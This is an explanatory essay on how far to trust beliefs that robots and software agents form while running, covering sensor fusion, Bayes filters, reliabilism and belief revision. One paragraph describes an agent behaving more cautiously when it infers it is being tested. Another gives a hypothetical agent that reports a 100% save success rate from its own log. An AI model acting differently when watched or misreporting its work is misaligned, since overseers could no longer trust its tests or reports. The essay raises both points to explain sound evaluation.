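# The dependability of knowledge that AI systems infer during operation

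## What machines come to believe while running

AI systems that act in the world, such as delivery robots, self-driving cars and software agents that operate computers for a user, depend on beliefs they infer during operation from sensor readings, messages and records of past events. Researchers draw on philosophy, probability theory and safety engineering to study when people are justified in relying on these beliefs. This remains difficult because a running system usually cannot check these beliefs directly against the facts, which may have changed since its designers finished their work.

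A delivery robot in an office building shows the difficulty on a small scale. At 10:00 its camera detects that a door between two corridors is open, and the robot marks the door as open on its map. It then leaves to deliver a parcel. When it plans its next trip at 10:10, the shortest route runs through that door. The map still shows the door as open, although someone could have shut it at 10:02.

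The entry is a run-time belief, something a deployed system infers about its environment while operating, whether or not it is true. The actual position of the door at ten past ten is the ground truth. The map is part of the robot's world model, its internal representation of the building and how the building responds to the robot's actions. Design-time knowledge is whatever designers or training put into the robot before deployment, such as the floor plan and the neural network that recognises doors. "Belief" here means stored content that steers the robot's actions, and does not imply an inner life.

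*Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Rakow, 2023) presents a formal model that starts from the premise that a system cannot access the ground truth. The system builds an internal picture of the world from sensor data and messages, and several versions of that picture may fit the data equally well. It chooses its actions using this picture because it has no other source of information. Often it cannot wait for certainty. In one of Rakow's examples, a car has no information on whether the road ahead is slippery, but it must keep driving because it cannot stop on the spot.

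### What designers supply and what the system works out

The distinction between design-time and run-time knowledge comes from the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis's *System Design in the Era of IoT* (2018). He defines design-time knowledge as the properties that engineers establish by analysing the system or by building it from parts with proven properties. Analysis can show, for example, that a lift's door is always closed when the cabin moves. Run-time knowledge comes from monitoring the system as it executes and deducing facts about it, such as that it has just violated a property, or from applying learning techniques. Sifakis proposes an architecture that keeps both kinds of knowledge in one repository, which a management layer consults when it chooses the system's next objective. He argues that engineers should settle predictable critical properties before deployment and leave the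 highly uncertain ones to detection and correction during operation.

He makes the split because designers of an open system such as a car cannot foresee every hazard in its lifetime. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022) argues that autonomous systems in general pose the same problem, because they run for years among people and surroundings whose behaviour their designers can hardly anticipate in full.

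Sifakis's definition covers properties of the system itself. A working robot also contains its designers' assumptions about its surroundings, many of them unproven, and it makes sense to count these as design-time knowledge too. This uses the word "knowledge" loosely, since some of these assumptions may be false. The knowledge base in Rakow's model holds rules, such as that cars drive on the road and not under it, and reports, such as a traffic jam ahead. The system treats all of them as true, but any of them may be false. Sifakis makes a similar concession when he ranks knowledge by how well it can be justified, with theorems at the top, then scientific laws, and then empirical knowledge, where he places most of what machine learning produces.

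The beliefs a machine forms while running combine new sensor data with prior knowledge. For example, a machine might see an open door at ten o'clock and still believe it is open at ten past. The camera supplied only an array of pixels, which a network trained months earlier classified as "open door". The belief at ten past also depends on the assumption that doors usually stay as they are for a while.

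*Long-Term Robot Navigation in Indoor Environments Estimating Patterns in Traversability Changes* (Nardi and Stachniss, 2019) shows how much a robot's learning can depend on the second sort of assumption. The robot learns patterns in which office doors are open. If the kitchen is open, for example, people are probably having coffee and their office doors are probably shut. The robot counts, trip by trip, which passages it found free or blocked together, and uses the counts to predict doors it has not yet seen on the current trip. But Nardi and Stachniss also list three assumptions: no passage changes during a trip, the order of the trips makes no difference, and a robot at a junction observes every adjoining passage. Under the first assumption, a door the robot saw open ten minutes ago on the same trip is still treated as certainly open, because the model cannot represent somebody shutting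 it in the meantime. Nardi and Stachniss deliberately restricted themselves to slow changes, and the simplification may do little harm on short trips. Even so, counts collected under it cannot be used to estimate how often doors move mid-trip. Someone has to supply that rate, or build a model that can learn it, before anyone can calculate how fast confidence in an old sighting should fall.

### State, behaviour and the system's own situation

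Run-time beliefs differ in what they are about, and the difference decides how anyone can check them.

Many of these beliefs concern the present state of the environment, such as that a door is open, that the object ahead is a bicycle, or that a file the agent tried to save is now on the disk. Checking such a belief requires an independent observation of the same thing at the same time, and the timing is easy to get wrong. If a robot believes at 10:10 that a door is open, a person who finds it shut at 10:20 has learned little about whether the robot was right. A contact sensor that logs every movement of the door would show whether it was open at 10:10.

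Other beliefs concern how the environment behaves. Suppose an automated laboratory heats a sample, detects gas, and infers that the compound decomposes when heated. Looking at the flask again cannot confirm this, because the belief also covers future heatings. The gas might have come from an impurity or a reaction with air. To check, the laboratory has to heat fresh samples, vary the temperature and the supplier, exclude air, and run a control. Such beliefs go out of date more slowly than beliefs about the state of a door, but their errors spread further because the system uses them to infer beliefs about particular cases. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of inferring from rain that a road is likely to be slippery. If the rule is wrong for a new road surface, a car that uses it will form a false belief about every such road it meets in the rain.

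Systems also form beliefs about their own situation. Sifakis divides an agent's environment into the World outside and the Self, which consists of its hardware, its software and the knowledge that guides its decisions. A car can keep driving with a map that is several years old, but it needs to recognise that the map is out of date. Such defects can be hard for a system to detect by itself. In another of his examples, a factory robot with failing sensors leaves parcels in the wrong places, and it asks for a sensor check only after the machines and people around it stop accepting its deliveries as reliable.

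An AI system may come to believe that it is being tested. The people who set up the test know whether this belief is true, which is rarely the case for beliefs about doors or compounds, but the belief can change the behaviour they are examining. If an agent acts more cautiously whenever it infers a test, it may be less cautious in work where it doesn't. Asking the agent whether it is being tested gives it another clue. A realistic test also lacks the features that would distinguish it from ordinary work, so the agent may not have enough evidence to tell which it is doing. Checkers can learn more by varying the clues without changing whether the agent is actually being tested, and observing whether its behaviour changes with them.

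### Justified reliance and past accuracy

Computer engineers have had a definition of dependability for decades. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 reference work by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines it as the ability to deliver service that "can justifiably be trusted", and trust as accepted dependence. Under a further criterion in the paper, a system is dependable if it avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. The system's specification must define what is acceptable for stated classes of faults and a given environment of use.

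The definition of dependability applies to single beliefs as well as to systems, and whether a belief is dependable depends on what it is used for. If a closed door means a two-minute detour for the delivery robot, a ten-minute-old sighting of the door open is good enough to plan by. If the robot is carrying blood to an operating theatre, the same sighting may not be good enough, even though the door is just as likely to be open.

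Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish an error, a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, from the failure itself, which occurs when the service goes wrong. If the robot's map wrongly marks a door as open, that is an error. It does no harm as long as no route leads through that door, so a clean record of deliveries is weak evidence that the robot's beliefs were true.

Accuracy on a past test set is narrower than dependability. It is the share of right answers on a fixed collection of cases, and it usually counts every mistake equally, however serious its consequences. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that it does not distinguish an agent that always fails on the same recognisable tasks from one that fails at random equally often. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably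 on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable working on its own. The chance of a mistake also grows with repeated use. Sifakis calculates that a system that correctly translates nine in ten requests into database queries gets through ten queries without a mistake only about 35% of the time. His figure assumes that the mistakes are independent. If they cluster, more runs are free of mistakes, but the remaining runs contain more of them.

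Sifakis also argues that passing the human driving test should not be enough for a machine to be allowed to drive. The test samples only a little behaviour, so examiners rely on the assumption that a human candidate has a mental model of the world, understands the rules and is aware of what other drivers intend. These assumptions have no support when the candidate is a machine. Ordinary testing also assumes that a driver who copes with a hard scenario will cope with an easier version of it, and Sifakis cites simulation experiments as evidence that even this does not hold for driving systems. He also asserts that the machine has no mental model at all. A driving test could not show whether it has one, but his argument against licensing the machine on the test alone does not depend on that claim.

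### When conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers built or tested a system and those in which it now runs. The inputs may look different, as when the robot moves to a building with doors of another colour. The mix of answers may change, as on a public holiday, when most office doors are shut. The relationship between input and answer may also change. If the owner replaces wooden doors with glass ones, a clear view of the corridor beyond no longer means that the door is open.

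*Enhancing Door-Status Detection for Autonomous Mobile Robots during Environment-Specific Operational Use* (Antonazzi, Luperto and colleagues, 2022) measured how well a door detector works in a building it was not trained on. Standard image collections show doors as people photograph them, well framed and from head height, whereas a robot sees them half hidden, one behind another, or barely distinct from the wall. The team therefore generated images from a robot's viewpoint in ten simulated homes. They trained a detector on nine homes and tested it in the tenth, repeating this for each home in turn. They scored it by average precision, which runs up to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the doors with fewer false alarms. The detector averaged 34 for closed doors and 48 for open ones. Roughly 150 labelled images from the new home, about an hour's work for one person, raised the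 scores to 55 and 60, and three times as many images raised both to 72.

So a modest amount of local ground truth greatly improved the detector. But the test images came from the same simulated home as the additional training images, and the team assumed that the doors would keep the same position and look while the robot was in service. The scores therefore don't show how well the detector would work after a refurbishment. Another finding bears on whether a system can correct itself. When the team used the detector's own guesses instead of a person's labels for the extra training, performance was about 20% below that of the untuned detector.

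### Confidence that can guide a decision

Many systems attach a confidence score to each belief, and users who cannot check whether the belief is true may want to rely on that score. Two separate properties, calibration and discrimination, determine whether they should. A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that claims made with 80% confidence are true 80% of the time. Its scores discriminate well if true beliefs tend to score higher than false ones, whatever the absolute values.

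Suppose a robot marks a hundred doors as open, and eighty of them are. If it assigns 80% confidence to every door, it is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is nil because the scores don't help anyone pick out which doors to check again. Another robot might assign 99% to the eighty open doors and 95% to the twenty closed ones. It is poorly calibrated, because every belief it holds at 95% is false, yet it discriminates perfectly. A planner that ignored every door scored below 97% would use only open doors. However, choosing that threshold requires a set of doors whose true positions are known.

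Calibration and discrimination need not improve together. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 language models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that calibration had improved noticeably in the recent ones, while discrimination had improved on a set of customer-service tasks but not on a set of general research tasks. Both properties are measured on past cases, so either can fail to hold under distribution shift.

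### Four questions for any piece of evidence

Evidence about run-time beliefs ranges from mathematical proofs to accident reports. Engineers often combine several kinds in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system has a required property in a stated environment. Four questions help establish what each piece of evidence can contribute.

The reliability of a check on a belief depends on what investigators compare the belief with. Trying a door shows whether it is locked, but consulting a second camera only compares one belief with another. Even an official answer key can be wrong. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer-service benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used. When the team dropped those tasks, measured calibration rose, because a faulty key makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident.

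The conditions covered by the evidence should be compared with the system's operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which it is meant to work. Evidence from ten simulated homes is some guide to an eleventh, but a poor guide to a hospital with automatic doors.

Evidence goes out of date at different rates. A sighting of a door may stay reliable for minutes, while a detector tuned to one building may stay reliable for as long as the doors look the same. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time, because an agent's reliability can decline unnoticed as conditions drift from those of the original test.

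A check on a robot's beliefs can miss some errors. If a second program checks the door detector's output using images from the same camera, mud on the lens can make both wrong. A log of failed deliveries omits any false belief that never affected a route. However many trips Nardi and Stachniss's robot makes, its counts cannot reveal that someone has closed a door behind it.

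## When a machine's belief counts as knowledge

If nobody has closed the door behind the robot, its belief that the door is open is true. Most philosophers would still hesitate to call it knowledge, because the robot would have believed the same thing if somebody had shut the door. Knowledge requires more than a belief that happens to be true, and theories of knowledge differ mainly in the condition they add to rule out luck. For an engineer deciding whether to rely on a machine, that condition matters more than the word "knowledge", because it determines which evidence to look for.

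### What a machine's state guarantees

In the 1980s the usual view in AI was that a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing it, or can derive one from other stored sentences. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, proposed the situated-automata approach, which is based instead on how the machine's state relates to the state of its environment over time. On this view a thermostat can know that a room is cold, although it contains no sentence about rooms. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, applied the idea to digital machines made of many components.

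Kaelbling and Rosenschein, in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* (1990), define knowledge for a variable x inside the machine, such as a sensor reading or a memory cell. In a given state of the world, x carries the information that p if p is true in every possible state in which x has the same value. The designer's constraints, which cover the laws of physics, the way the sensors work and the behaviour of the rest of the machine, determine which states count as possible. As long as these constraints hold, the actual state is one of the possible states, so x cannot carry the information that p when p is false.

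Suppose a delivery robot needs to know whether a store room is locked. A contact sensor in the frame reads 1 when the door is shut, and a sensor in the lock reads 1 when the bolt is out. The door is locked only when it is shut with the bolt out. If both sensors always work, there are four possible states.

| Door | Bolt | Contact sensor | Bolt sensor | Locked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | in | 0 | 0 | no |
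| open | out | 0 | 1 | no |
| shut | in | 1 | 0 | no |
| shut | out | 1 | 1 | yes |

A 1 from the contact sensor is compatible with both rows in which the door is shut, so that reading alone does not carry the information that the door is locked. A 1 from the bolt sensor does not carry it either, since people can leave a door ajar with its bolt sticking out. But both sensors read 1 only in the last row, so the two readings together carry that information. *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1990) gives the general rule that if M<sub>a</sub>(u) is the set of states compatible with value u at location a, then the states compatible with u at a and v at b are the intersection M<sub>a</sub>(u) ∩ M<sub>b</sub>(v).

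Suppose a cleaner leaves a magnet stuck to the frame, so that the contact sensor reads 1 whether the door is open or closed. The table then needs another row, in which the door is open, the bolt is out and both sensors read 1. Although nothing inside the robot has changed, it no longer knows that the door is locked, even on evenings when it is, because an open door could produce the same readings. The readings still guarantee that the bolt is out, but not that the door is closed.

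A second contact sensor would protect the robot against a fault in the first. As long as either one works, two readings of 1 guarantee a shut door. The second sensor would not help if the magnet were strong enough to trip both. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one shared cause makes several supposedly independent components fail.

The 1990 report also gives a method for building memory that stays true. At each clock tick, the machine combines what its old memory value guarantees with what the new input guarantees, then stores a value representing what must be true one tick later. A compiler does the logical reasoning before deployment, so the running machine needs only a circuit that updates in constant time. Rosenschein proves by induction that the memory never becomes false, since it is true at the start and every update preserves its truth. The proof assumes that the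 inputs are accurate and the designer has correctly described how the world can change.

The method gives a severe result for the office door. One tick after the robot sees that the door is open, somebody may have pushed it shut, so the robot's memory guarantees only that the door was open a tick ago. If the designer adds Nardi and Stachniss's assumption that no passage changes during a trip, the robot knows at 10:10 that the door is open, provided the assumption is true. A robot with the same map and camera but without that assumption doesn't know whether the door is open.

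The definition is just as strict about sensors. If a contact sensor can misread once in a million times, there is a possible state in which it reads 1 and the door is open, so a reading of 1 never carries the information that the door is shut. Hardly anything a neural network infers from a camera image would meet this definition. Rosenschein and a visiting student, Michal Irani, therefore developed a version for correlations that are only probable. Rosenschein and Kaelbling explain that this version made machines harder to build from separately designed parts, because adding a component can remove information, which never happens in the strict version. For example, a shut door may make it 95% likely that the store room is locked, but a 0 from the bolt sensor then reduces that probability to zero. Their remedy was to have designers assert bounds on such probabilities, but those bounds are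 also design-time knowledge and may be wrong.

### Beliefs inside a designed world

Cars and robots mostly act on beliefs that could be false, which the strict version of situated automata leaves out. Rakow (2022) focuses on such beliefs in *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* ("doxastic" means relating to belief). Her model starts with a design-time world, a graph of all the states the designers consider, with arrows showing how actions by the system and its environment lead from one state to another. She adds a list of goals in order of priority, a knowledge base that may change during a mission, the observations the system can make and a finite set of beliefs it can hold. Each belief is a set of alternative realities, each with a past, a present and possible futures. A belief formation function assigns a belief to every history of observations, given the current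 knowledge base.

Her running example is a car turning left across the path of an oncoming one. A fast oncoming car will clear the junction in time, but a slow one would hit the turning car. The turning car cannot observe the other car's speed or position, only its colour. The turning car's knowledge base contains the rule that red cars are fast and blue cars are slow, but its colour sensor swaps red and blue unless the cars are less than two squares apart.

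At first, the car believes that a slow car is fast, or the reverse. This false belief does no harm, because the best first move is one square forward in either case. From there the car sees the true colour, corrects its belief, including its belief about what it saw earlier, and then turns or drives on as it should.

Rakow then supposes that the sensor is permanently broken and always swaps the colours. A car programmed to turn whenever it believes the other is slow would now perform perfectly, since the other car is in fact fast. But its belief about the other car would be wrong on every trip, and if that belief were true, turning would cause a collision. Rakow's definition of an "autonomous-decisive" system excludes such cases. The system must choose actions that are best according to the content of its beliefs, and must do no worse than it could by acting directly on the same observations.

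Her main theorem states that, for systems of this kind, an algorithm can always determine whether some belief formation function and strategy would let the system achieve its goals down to a chosen priority, and can construct them if they exist. The algorithm takes as input everything in the model except the belief formation function. It finds the actions that each possible belief would justify, deletes from the design-time world every move that no permitted belief supports, and searches what remains for a winning strategy. It treats the environment as an opponent, so any strategy it finds works whatever the environment does within the model.

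This guarantees much more about the system's actions than about its beliefs. In the proof, Rakow takes the winning strategy and assigns to each history of observations a belief that is consistent with the knowledge base and leads the system to make the winning move. The belief need not be true, and she notes that a system might not even consider the truth possible. Designers can tie beliefs more closely to the facts by adding requirements to the knowledge base, for instance that beliefs must be consistent with the last two observations, but this helps only when the observations are correct.

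The larger gap is between the world model and real traffic. Rakow treats the design-time world as the ground truth and leaves its differences from the real world to later design steps. In the example, every red car is fast because she built the world that way. If real traffic included one slow red car, the turning car would see its colour correctly, infer that it was fast, and drive into its path. The proof would still be valid, but only for a road without that car. In her 2023 report, Rakow accepts that no world model will match reality and leaves the robustness of beliefs against the unknown to future work.

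### Reliable processes that nobody can inspect

The philosopher Alvin Goldman set a more forgiving standard in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). On his theory, process reliabilism, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, and a process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. A contact sensor that errs once in a million easily meets this standard. Justified beliefs can be false, so a belief must also be true to count as knowledge. The believer does not have to know, or even believe, that the process is reliable. This suits machines, since a door detector can be reliable without representing its own reliability.

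Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, extend reliabilism to computations that people cannot follow. They argue that a belief based on a simulation is justified if the simulation is a reliable process, a view they call computational reliabilism. They start from what the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that matter to whether its result is justified. Nobody could check every step of a large simulation in a lifetime, even with access to them all. If justification required such a check, scientists would have no right to believe their simulations.

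Durán and Formanek also change Goldman's theory, which does not require anyone to show that a process is reliable and so cannot explain why scientists spend so much effort testing their software. They let researchers rely on a computation without surveying its steps, but require them to give reasons for trusting the methods that support it. They accept several sources of reliability. Verification establishes that a program correctly solves the equations behind it, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real system. In robustness analysis, researchers build models with different structures and look for results that all the models share, which are unlikely to come from a quirk of one model. Researchers can also appeal to a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, or to expert knowledge. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak on its own, because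 it can be idiosyncratic, and verification and validation stronger, but they offer no scale for measuring the difference.

For a door detector, validation would mean comparing its output with doors that somebody has tried to open. Agreement between several detectors is weaker evidence, since they may have learned the same mistake from the same photographs. Durán and Formanek cite work in which researchers treated agreement between different simulations as evidence of their reliability. Comparing simulations can expose an error in one of them, but not a false assumption that they all share.

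The sources need support of their own. Durán and Formanek mention a well-known simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated. If a faulty random-number generator supplies the starting positions, researchers cannot trust the results, even if the rest of the program is sound. A trustworthy result therefore requires a chain of reliable processes, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends. Durán has since extended the theory from simulations to more kinds of algorithms, where the same question arises.

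### Choosing the track record

Reliability is a property of a type of process, but the process that produces any given belief belongs to many types at once. In a case Goldman described in 1976, a driver sees a real barn in a district full of papier-mâché barn fronts, which he would also have mistaken for barns. His way of recognising barns is reliable across the country but unreliable in that district.

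Suppose people checked 10,000 sightings by a robot's door detector and found that 9,500 were correct, or 95%. Of the 10,000 sightings, 500 came after dark, and 400 of those were correct, or 80%. Twenty of the sightings after dark were of glass doors, and 9 of those were correct, or 45%. The robot now detects a glass door after dark. This sighting belongs to all three classes, and their success rates support different decisions. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman's *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998) argues that reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, have no principled way to choose among such classes. Narrowing the class to this sighting alone does not help, because its success rate would be either 100% or 0%, and a belief would then be justified whenever it was true.

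James Beebe proposed in 2004 that, among processes of the same general sort, the right class is the broadest one in which no further division would change the success rate. By this standard, an engineer should separate glass doors from wooden ones if the detector does worse on glass. A published accuracy figure that combines the two can hide that difference. But 20 sightings are too few to establish a success rate with any precision, and engineers can't divide the cases by a factor that wasn't recorded. Other philosophers reply that rival theories of justification face the same problem, which may help defend reliabilism but doesn't help anyone choose a test set.

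In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (*Minds and Machines*, 2026), Schmidt and Blatt argue that the belief-forming process must include the person who reads the output. If a screen shows "door, 100%", a beginner may be certain that there is a door, while someone who knows the recogniser's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore contribute to a reliable process for one user and an unreliable one for another. Their main case is a rescue robot for sites such as a suspected bomb laboratory. Its radiation map is designed to detect radiation from solid objects, and gamma rays can mask alpha or beta rays. A police officer who doesn't know this can form a false and dangerous belief from a map that is working as designed.

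Schmidt and Blatt also object that computational reliabilism has no threshold for how often a process must be right. They argue that the threshold should rise with the moral stakes, and illustrate this with a standard example from philosophy. In it, you put off depositing a cheque because you remember that your bank opens on Saturdays. If a delay would cost you a small fine, your memory seems good enough for knowledge. If a delay would be disastrous, it seems you ought to check the opening hours first. Purists reply that the stakes affect only what you should do, not what you know. Engineers don't need to settle this dispute, because higher stakes require better evidence on either view, as with the robot carrying blood.

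Few users can assess any of this themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want institutions to certify systems together with the training of their users. Developers would have to give the certifiers a "construction model", which lists the main components, the design choices and the problems they foresee. Because certifiers need this information, reliability can only partly replace transparency. Users would also need grounds for trusting the certifier.

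Durán had accepted part of Schmidt and Blatt's criticism before they published it. They quote a 2025 article in which he says that the process is broader than the algorithm and includes the setting in which people design, use and maintain it, but they think he does not work out the consequences. They accept that for fully automated machines it may make sense to measure the computer's reliability alone. But someone still decides to let such a machine run, and that person needs a justified belief about how often, and under which conditions, the machine's beliefs are true.

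### A gauge compared with its own readings

In *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000), the philosopher Jonathan Vogel describes a driver named Roxanne who trusts her fuel gauge without any evidence that it works. The gauge is in fact reliable. Vogel shows how she could then build up a record for it:

1. The gauge reads "full", and Roxanne concludes that the tank is full. A reliable process produced this true belief, so a reliabilist has to count it as knowledge.
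2. She also sees that the gauge reads "full". Her eyesight is reliable, so she knows this too.
3. She combines the two beliefs and concludes that the gauge is right on this occasion.
4. She repeats this for weeks, at whatever level the needle stands, and notes a correct reading every time.
5. From this unbroken record she infers that the gauge is reliable.

Each step uses a kind of reasoning that reliabilists normally accept. Yet Roxanne has never checked the fuel level any other way, and a gauge stuck at "full" would have produced the same perfect record. This is the bootstrapping problem. Stewart Cohen argued in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002) that it affects every theory that lets a source provide knowledge before anyone knows it is reliable. In his example, a boy worries that a red-looking table might be white but lit by red light. His father replies that the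 table looks red, so it is red, and so it can't be a white table under red light.

Such knowledge is even easier to get in situated automata. A background constraint holds in every possible state, so every value of every variable carries the information that the constraint holds. If the contact sensor can never fail, the robot automatically "knows" this without testing it. Rosenschein and Kaelbling also note that their definition satisfies a standard logic of knowledge called S5, in which anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. But this doesn't let the robot check itself, because when the cleaner leaves the magnet on the frame, the robot loses both kinds of knowledge without receiving any signal.

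One reply is to reject Roxanne's first step, on the grounds that a gauge gives knowledge only to someone who already knows that it is reliable. This blocks the argument, but she then has to learn about the gauge from another source, whose reliability she must also know. She would need further sources without end, or would have to return to one she had already used. James Van Cleve and others prefer to accept some circular support, since the alternative seems to be that nobody knows anything. Michael Bergmann adds that such circularity is harmless only when the person had no doubts about the source to begin with. That exception is little use to engineers, who usually test a sensor because they are unsure whether it is reliable.

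Other philosophers accept that Roxanne can learn the fuel level from the gauge, but deny that she can learn anything about the gauge from her record. Michael Titelbaum objects to investigations that could never have produced an unfavourable result, and Jonathan Weisberg objects to using a method's conclusions to support the method itself. This seems the most useful reply for judging machines, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose Roxanne thinks it equally likely that the gauge is sound or faulty. Comparing the gauge with itself yields agreement in both cases, so a thousand agreements leave the probability that it is sound at 50%. Now suppose she uses a dipstick, which can disagree with the gauge. If a sound gauge would agree with the dipstick 95% of the time and a faulty one 30% of the time, one agreement raises the probability to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.30), or 76%. The dipstick is not perfect either,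 and her two percentages depend on how good it is.

A system that checks itself can make Roxanne's error without anyone noticing. For example, a software agent might write "file saved" in its log after every attempt to save a file, then use the log to report a 100% success rate. The log records only what the agent believed each time, so the report would be the same even if half the files were missing. Retraining a system on its own conclusions has a similar flaw, which may be why the door detector in Antonazzi and colleagues' experiment got worse when it learned from its own guesses.

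Self-checks are still worth running when they can reveal an error. If the robot expects to see a corridor through an open door and its camera shows a wall, it has learned that something is wrong. Contradictions between beliefs also reveal errors, although consistent beliefs can all be false. Instead of counting log entries, the software agent could read each file back from storage and compare the contents with what it meant to save. This can reveal a missing file. But if the contents come from a temporary copy in memory, the agent may find every file in place although nothing has reached the disk.

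## Updating a belief as evidence arrives and ages

The dipstick calculation for Roxanne's fuel gauge used Bayes' rule once, on a gauge that stayed the same. A robot has to apply the rule again with every new reading, and the door it is reasoning about may move between readings. The usual method is the Bayes filter, which keeps a probability for each possible state of the environment and recalculates these probabilities in two steps.

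The prediction step allows for change since the last calculation. If b(x′) is the probability the robot gave to an earlier state x′, and P(x | x′) is the chance that x′ has since turned into x, the new probability of x is

b⁻(x) = Σ<sub>x′</sub> P(x | x′) · b(x′)

The correction step takes account of a new sensor reading z. It multiplies the probability of each state by the chance of getting that reading in that state, then divides by the total so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

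b(x) = P(z | x) · b⁻(x) / Σ<sub>y</sub> P(z | y) · b⁻(y)

Rosenschein and Kaelbling's memory circuits follow much the same two steps, but they store only which states remain possible. Assigning each state a probability lets a robot learn from a sensor that is sometimes wrong, but the designer has to supply probabilities for how the sensor errs, P(z | x), and how the world changes, P(x | x′).

### Two reports about one door

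Suppose the robot has no idea whether a door is open, so it starts at 0.5. Its detector reports "open" with probability 0.9 if the door is open and 0.2 if it is closed. After one report of "open", the correction step gives

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

The arithmetic is easier with odds. Each independent report of "open" multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. Even odds become 4.5 to 1 after one report and 20.25 to 1 after two, which is a probability of about 0.95.

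Multiplying twice is correct only if the two reports' errors are independent. Suppose the software processes the same camera frame twice. Like Roxanne's comparison of the gauge with itself, the second report adds no information, so the probability that the door is open should stay at 0.82. A filter that treats the report as new evidence raises it to 0.95. The error from this double counting grows quickly with each copy. After ten copies of one frame, the filter puts the chance that the door is closed at about one in 3.4 million, when the evidence supports 18%.

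Many real cases lie in between. Suppose the second report copies the first half the time and is independent otherwise. After a first report of "open", the second will also be "open" with probability 0.95 if the door is open and 0.6 if it is closed. A second "open" report therefore raises the odds that the door is open by a factor of only 1.6, which brings the probability to 0.88. Successive frames from a stationary camera can be related in this way, since glare that causes a detection error in one frame will probably still be there in the next. A similar problem can arise when robots share a map. Robot A reports an open door, robot B copies the entry, and A later treats B's entry as confirmation.

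### How fast a sighting fades

Now let some time pass without a reading. Suppose that in any minute the door has a probability r of changing state, whichever state it is in. The prediction step then moves the belief towards 0.5, and after n minutes it stands at

b<sub>n</sub> = 0.5 + (b<sub>0</sub> − 0.5) · (1 − 2r)<sup>n</sup>

| Minutes since the last report | Probability of "open" if r = 0.01 | Probability of "open" if r = 0.05 |
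|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 60 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

If doors really change state with probability 0.05 a minute, a robot should be 66% confident that a door is still open ten minutes after seeing it open. If its designer assumed 0.01, it still reports 87%. The excess confidence comes entirely from the designer's estimate of how often doors move, not from faulty arithmetic or a failing camera. Only about 66% of the doors that the robot marks as 87% likely to be open will be open, so a planner that accepts any door above 80% will send it to many closed ones.

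The wrong rate also slows the robot's response to new evidence. Suppose the camera now reports "closed", which it does with probability 0.1 if the door is open and 0.8 if it is closed. With the right rate, the robot's belief that the door is open drops from 0.66 to 0.19. With the wrong rate of 0.01, it drops from 0.87 to 0.46, which leaves the robot almost undecided.

The belief fades towards 0.5 only because opening and closing are equally likely in this example. In general, it moves towards the share of time the door spends open. A fire door on a spring might close with probability 0.5 in any minute and open with probability 0.05, so it is open about 9% of the time. Two minutes after a sighting that leaves the robot 95% sure that door is open, the robot should put the chance that it is open at about 27%.

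### Whether the belief was wrong or the door moved

At 10:10 the robot tries the door and finds it shut. Either somebody closed it after ten o'clock, or it was already shut then and the camera was wrong. Logicians treat these cases differently. *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (Katsuno and Mendelzon, 1992) defines update as changing stored beliefs when the world changes, and revision as taking in new information about a world that has stayed the same.

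The best-known rules for revision were published in 1985 by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. They imply that an agent simply adds any new information that is consistent with what it already believes. *Relevance in Belief Update* (Aravanis, 2021) works through a case from Katsuno and Mendelzon in which this goes wrong. Someone looks into a dim room and can see that either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not which. They tell a robot to make sure that the book is on the floor. Once the robot has done so, revision leads to the conclusion that the magazine is on the table, even though it may have been on the floor all along. Update instead applies the robot's action to each possibility, which gives the right conclusion that the table is now empty if the book was on it and still holds the magazine if not.

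The two operations correspond roughly to the two steps of the Bayes filter. Suppose the book and the magazine each start with a 0.5 probability of being the one item on the table. If the robot treats "the book is not on the table" as a sensor reading, the correction step raises the magazine's probability to 1. If it treats the same fact as the result of an action, the prediction step moves the book's 0.5 to the possibility that the table is empty and leaves the magazine's probability at 0.5.

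Katsuno and Mendelzon also set rules for update, but Aravanis shows that a method can satisfy all of them and still conclude that the magazine has moved to the table. The rules require each possibility to change as little as possible but don't define a small change, so a method may treat swapping the book for the magazine as a smaller change than clearing the table. Aravanis adds a requirement, adapted from the logician Rohit Parikh, that news about the book must not change beliefs about anything irrelevant to it. Somebody still has to decide what is irrelevant in a real building, where opening one door can cause a draught that slams another. Aravanis offers a version that accounts for causes, which he calls at least a partial solution.

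Friedman and Halpern (1994), in *A Knowledge-Based Framework for Belief Change, Part II*, found that Katsuno and Mendelzon's account of update depends on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI. One difficulty follows from the definition of update, which carries every old possibility forward, so a robot that only updates can't discover that an earlier belief was wrong.

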